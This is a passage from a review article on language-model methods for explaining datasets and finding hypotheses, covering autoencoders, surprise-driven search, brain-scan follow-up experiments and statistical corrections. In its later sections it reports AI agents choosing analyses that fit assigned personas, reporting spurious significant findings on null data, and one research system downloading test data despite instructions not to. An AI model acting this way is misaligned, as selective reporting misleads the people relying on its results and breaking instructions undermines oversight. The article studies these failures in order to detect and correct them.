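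They argue that the failures occur because an autoencoder's features contain less information than the representation they summarise, which gives a detector built on the original representation an advantage. This matters less in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the feature. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it may still suggest the right concept.

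I find no flaw in the distinction itself, but it doesn't show that autoencoders find more unknown concepts than a good prompt does.

 

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the two approaches at describing how AI models differ and found plain language-model methods competitive.

### Comparing AI models by what they write

That task suits dataset explanation because researchers can generate as much new text as they need. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model read other models' answers and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features each answer activated. They treated features much more common in one model's answers as hypotheses, and a language model then checked every answer for each hypothesized property.

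Jiang and colleagues found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs asked at the end how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket. On average, their method found larger differences than two methods that used only language models, and those two methods cost two to eight times as much.

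*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compares a model before and after a change. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. To validate the description, another language model uses it to judge which version wrote a held-out answer. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personas, at least one validated description identified the persona in every run.

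The method also found side effects. After researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began to describe entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. For another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality passed. Passing shows only that a description helped to tell the two versions of a model apart. Many descriptions combine several claimed differences, some of which may be wrong.

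### Searching a table for surprises

The methods above all start with a question or an outcome to explain, but *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a table and a description of it. A data-analysis agent proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, reads the result and moves on to another, up to 500 times. Since it has no goal to guide the search, it looks for results that change how likely the language model rates a hypothesis to be true.

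To measure this, the system prompts the model many times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, first without the result of the analysis and then with it. Suppose the model outputs "true" eight times out of ten without the result and zero times out of ten with it. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the first ten answers, which gives a mean belief of 9/12, or 0.75. Adding the second ten answers to the same count lowers the mean to 9/22, or about 0.41.

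Bayesian surprise measures how much the two belief distributions behind these means differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A result counts as surprising only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, as it does here. A fall from 0.83 to 0.68 would not count.

The system combines the model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence, because the model does this badly on its own. GPT-4o's mean belief that health predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it was given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, this fell to 0.51, as if its earlier belief had no effect. Combining the two sets of answers gave 0.74.

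The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the analyses along its branch. To choose where to go next, the system scores each branch by adding its share of surprising results so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely visited branches. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in programs that play Go. It keeps the system from pursuing only the first promising idea.

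Across 21 datasets, some of them from DiscoveryBench, this search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than rival searches with the same budget. That is a modest gain, given that the search was designed to maximise surprising results. With o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, it did no better than a greedy search that always follows the best branch. A script that ran simple statistics without a language model also found an average of 109 surprising results per dataset, from analyses that took under ten minutes, though Agarwal and colleagues describe them as shallow.

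### Surprising to whom?

AutoDiscovery searches for results with high Bayesian surprise, and 67% of those it found also surprised people. When the researchers instead had the search maximise the model's direct answer to whether a result was surprising, the figure was 11%, so Bayesian surprise was the better guide to what people find surprising.

However, the 67% doesn't match the paper's breakdown by how familiar the annotators were with the subject, which gives 64%, 66% and 62% for low, medium and high familiarity. No weighted average of those three numbers can be 67%. The overall figure may come from first combining the three annotators' ratings of each hypothesis, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation. The discrepancy is small, and "about two thirds" or slightly less is a fair reading.

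The paper calls its raters domain experts, but the researchers recruited them on Prolific, a site for paid survey work, and required a master's degree or PhD in a broad area such as engineering or natural science. The raters judged their own familiarity with each dataset and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They found the hypotheses from all four versions of the search about equally interesting and useful, so the more surprising ones weren't noticeably more valuable.

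Surprise has other weaknesses as a guide. GPT-4o's beliefs moved from "supported" to "unsupported" more often than the reverse, so a typical surprise is a plausible guess that failed. Such failures can be valuable, but one of the datasets covers only about 80 brain donors, and a test on so few people can easily miss a real effect. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) also objects that the score measures a change in the model's belief, "not necessarily a scientific surprise". *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that some results count as surprising even though they follow from earlier discoveries in the same run, and it updates the model's beliefs during the run to prevent this.

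In *Searching for What Matters*, when the best agent missed a planted hypothesis, it had usually already come across the right variable but failed to work out exactly how that variable affected the outcome. More proposals may therefore not be what such agents need most.

None of this shows whether AutoDiscovery's results are true. Annotators checked 175 analyses from one dataset and judged about 98% of them to be sensible tests that the code carried out faithfully. But a faithful analysis can still pick up a chance pattern, and an agent that runs 500 analyses on one table will find many. Agarwal and colleagues report no test of any surprising result on fresh data, so these results have been checked only on the table they came from.

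## Follow-up experiments and studies of false findings

Brain imaging is well suited to new experiments, the strictest kind of test. To test the explanation that some part of the brain responds to descriptions of food, researchers can write a text about food and have someone read it in a scanner.

In the 2022 iPrompt study, Singh, Morris and colleagues used their algorithm to name the category of words that each of many small brain regions responds to, but they did not test the names with new scans. They also had no known correct answers to compare the names with, so they could show only that neighbouring regions tended to get similar categories. This is weak evidence that the names are right, because neighbouring regions give similar signals in a scanner anyway, and wrong names could show the same pattern.

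### From brain scans to stories and back

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the missing follow-up experiment in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. They started with brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. The scans measure blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in cubes called voxels, here 2.6 millimetres wide. For each voxel, the researchers fitted an encoding model, a regression that predicts how strongly the voxel will respond from a language model's numerical representation of the words the person is hearing.

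Many of these models predict well, but a neuroscientist can't tell from their weights what each voxel responds to. To find a description in words, the researchers ran each encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words. They gave GPT-4 a sample of the phrases with the highest predicted responses and asked for themes they shared, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote new phrases on each candidate theme, and the researchers kept the theme whose phrases raised the predicted response most.

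So far, the themes explain only the encoding model. To test them on the brain, researchers had GPT-4 write stories in which each paragraph focused on a different voxel's theme, and the same three people read the stories in the scanner. If a theme is right, its voxel should respond more during the paragraph on that theme than during the others.

This happened for 41 of 51 voxels, compared with about half expected from worthless explanations. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the maximum possible increase is 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels, because scans are noisy and encoding models are imperfect. That maximum is a rough estimate. They list it voxel by voxel for only one person, for whom it averages 0.53 to 0.83 depending on how they trim extreme predictions, and the response of the voxel labelled "birthdays" exceeded its estimated maximum.

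The researchers blame most failures on the encoding models, because the paragraphs matched their themes and the models mostly predicted strong responses to them. All of these models had predicted held-out scans well, so a pattern can pass a check on held-out data and still fail when someone acts on it. The best sign that an explanation would work was its stability, meaning that two encoding models built on different language models agreed about which phrases excite the voxel.

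For each person, the researchers took the 40 most stable of 500 well-predicted voxels, then hand-picked a varied set of 17 to test. The figure of 41 in 51 is therefore not an estimate of how often such explanations would be right across the whole brain.

An explanation that passes may also be partial. When the researchers predicted each voxel's response from the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text, they did only about half as well as with the full encoding model. When they tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one raised the response. The "birthdays" voxel may respond to social gatherings in general, and a paragraph about a birthday party would raise its response either way.

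### Telling brain regions apart

Researchers can also use generative causal testing to look for differences between regions that seem alike. In a test of three regions known to respond to places, the paragraph written for any one of them at first excited all three. The researchers then searched for explanations that should excite one region but not the other two. In one subject, this worked for two of the three regions. Place names distinguished the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" distinguished the parahippocampal place area, while "spatial positioning and directions" still excited all three. "Unappetizing foods" is a strange label for a region known for its response to scenes. It may distinguish the region well from its neighbours, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a description of what the region does.

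The closest thing to a discovery came from the prefrontal cortex, where earlier work had suggested there might be many small specialised areas. The researchers marked out 582 candidate regions in one person and 535 in another, kept the 73 and 128 with stable explanations, and tested them with new stories. Of these, 47 passed in the first person (64%) and 21 in the second (16%). Some of these regions respond to one person noticing another ("the guard spotted us"), others to reported speech, times of day or measurements, and many lie in similar places in both people. With such different success rates, it is hard to say how common these regions are. Still, the researchers did not take them from an existing list, and they fixed the explanations before the scans that tested them.

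The same search can serve as an adversarial experiment, which tries to disprove a claim. Some neuroscientists think the regions of the brain's language network all do the same thing. Antonello and colleagues searched for stories that would excite one of five such regions but not the others, in two people, and found none. This supports the claim only if the search would have found such stories if they existed. That is uncertain, because the search had already failed to isolate one of the three place regions.

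### When an agent chooses what to report

Most dataset explanations rest on one dataset and are never tested in a second experiment. Someone who analyses that dataset in enough ways can usually find an analysis that supports the conclusion they hoped for.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, showed how easily AI agents can do this. They reused the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, which 42 teams of human researchers had already tried to answer from the same survey data. Teams critical of immigration tended to find that it reduces support, and teams in favour tended to find the opposite.

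The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the same data and a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any to reach a particular answer. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, 72% of the 0.028 gap between the human teams. A gap of 0.008 remained even when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years to remove any real relationship.

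In the logs, both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened when they chose final models that suited their personas. One important decision was whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive. The second measure made a positive effect much more likely, and agents with the pro-immigration persona used it more often.

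Either measure is defensible, so a reviewer who sees only the final report has little to object to. Across this question and three others, a separate AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses. Human reviewers with statistical training, deciding by majority vote, passed 78% of a sample of 40.

Miao and colleagues therefore want agents to log every analysis they try, so that readers can compare a reported result with the rest. Their m-value measures how unusual it is:

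m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ the reported one) and (share with a result ≥ the reported one)

If agents log 1,000 acceptable analyses and ten of them give an effect at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same collection. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05.

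An m-value doesn't show whether a result is right. A team that avoided a mistake everyone else made would get a small one, and a wrong result can get a large one if most of the logged analyses share its flaw. The value also depends on which models and personas produced the collection.

### Pressure to find something

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced the persona effect with Sonnet 4.6, but the two personas gave almost the same results with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. This is an improvement, but the agents still favoured significant results.

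The researchers simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers then asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result least often, 54% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna most often, 98% of the time. Random assignment does not prevent such false findings, because an agent can still choose among outcomes and subgroups. The same is true of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors.

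Three of the four agents applied multiple-testing corrections to nearly all their significant results, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline. The corrections were also unreliable. The methods that work for a list of 500 hypotheses require the list to be fixed in advance, whereas an agent counts the tests it ran, and it might have run others if the data had looked different. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

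### Rerunning the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of what it did before. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each, which takes little compute. They call a subsample favourable if its p-value is at or below the one the agent reported, and unfavourable otherwise. They then give both kinds of subsample to fresh agents with the original prompt and count how often these agents choose the same analysis.

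If *p* is the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of agents that choose the analysis again on favourable subsamples, and *a*₀ the share that do so on unfavourable ones, then

corrected *p* = *p* *a*₁ / (*p* *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀)

If an agent ignores the results when choosing its analysis, the two shares are equal and the formula returns *p* unchanged. In one test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported a negative effect with a p-value of 0.0123, after trying six outcomes and choosing the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so *a*₁ is 0.158 and *a*₀ is 0.064. The corrected p-value is about 0.03, so the result is still significant, but by a smaller margin.

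The m-value of that result was 0.23. Many other analyses gave an effect at least as negative, so the result was typical of what agents find in these data. But the agent had picked it partly for its significance, which a researcher who relied on the m-value alone would have missed.

In the simulated trials, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, where the researchers had ensured that the treatment could have no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 6%. The correction also reduces statistical power and requires hundreds of extra agent runs for each finding. When the researchers added a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the corrected test. It seems better to choose the analysis in advance if the question is clear from the start.

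The method also works only if fresh agents choose the original analysis reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials none did, so there was no estimate, and a prompt such as "find me something interesting" would make this more common. A user who reads the first answer and asks for a better one adds a selection step that the reruns don't reproduce. The method also assumes that the p-value would have been valid if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance, so it can't correct for a misleading comparison.

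### Differences that reverse within subgroups

A comparison can be misleading because of confounding, in which a third factor is related to both things under study. In this invented example, there are 1,000 patient reports on each of two drugs, and the entries give the number that mention nausea.

| Reports from | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| First month of treatment | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
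| Later months | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All months | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

Nausea is more common on drug B both in the first month and later. It looks more common on drug A overall only because most of drug A's reports come from the first month, when nausea is common on either drug. The validity score V for "mentions nausea" is 0.12, and held-out reports would confirm it because they have the same mix of early and late patients. Correcting for multiple testing would not remove the difference either.

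In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) have the researcher name such factors, called covariates, before the search begins. They change the regression that HypotheSAEs uses to select features. One version subtracts each subgroup's average from the features and the outcome, so that only differences within subgroups count. It also gives rare subgroups extra weight. Applied to the table, this version would compare early reports with early reports and late reports with late reports, and would point to drug B.

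This version assumes that the difference has the same direction in every subgroup. If drug A caused more nausea than drug B at first and less later, the two effects could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues have a second version that adds a regression term for each combination of feature and covariate, so that a feature can matter in only one subgroup.

They tested both versions on summaries of US Congress bills with planted differences, and scored how closely the hypotheses matched those differences on a scale from 0 to 1. When the relevant subgroup was rare, the first version scored 0.73 and the unadjusted method 0.39. A language model that was simply shown the texts with their subgroup labels scored 0.06. When the difference changed direction between two periods, the second version scored 0.60 and the unadjusted method 0.48.

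There is little evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues returned to the congressional speeches that had yielded "I ask unanimous consent" and adjusted for whether a speech discussed policy or procedure, but procedural talk remained prominent. On these speeches and a set of maths lessons, experts gave the hypotheses found only by the adjusted method an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, against 2.5 for those found only by the unadjusted method. But the comparison covered only five hypotheses from each method, and each dataset had two raters.

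Testing many text features together in one regression offers similar protection. It can show, for example, whether headlines that mention surprise still get more clicks when the other features in the regression are held constant. But neither approach can adjust for unrecorded factors, such as the clinical details missing from the Reddit study of semaglutide and tirzepatide.

### Auditing the record

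Other false findings come from simpler mistakes, such as misreporting the results of an analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, script and result. Audit agents can then search this record, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

To test the auditors, the researchers took 50 claims from a report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The best auditor scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the auditor catches every altered claim and raises no false alarms. Without the record, it scored 0.268. In a second, small test, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25.

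An audit also found that the system had downloaded the test data, despite instructions not to, during a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers went back to a saved state from before the download, blocked the source and reran the later rounds.

Audits of this kind work best when the report and the record disagree, so they can miss a faulty definition that appears in both. In a study of home insurance in Florida, for instance, 17.1% of homeowners reported spending nothing on it. Queen and colleagues point out that some of them may have paid through their mortgage without listing the premium separately. If an agent called all these homeowners uninsured, its report would still match the data and the code, and an auditor that reran the analysis would get 17.1% again. The economist who worked on the study also had to keep steering the system away from causal claims,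 because the study was only meant to describe who pays what.
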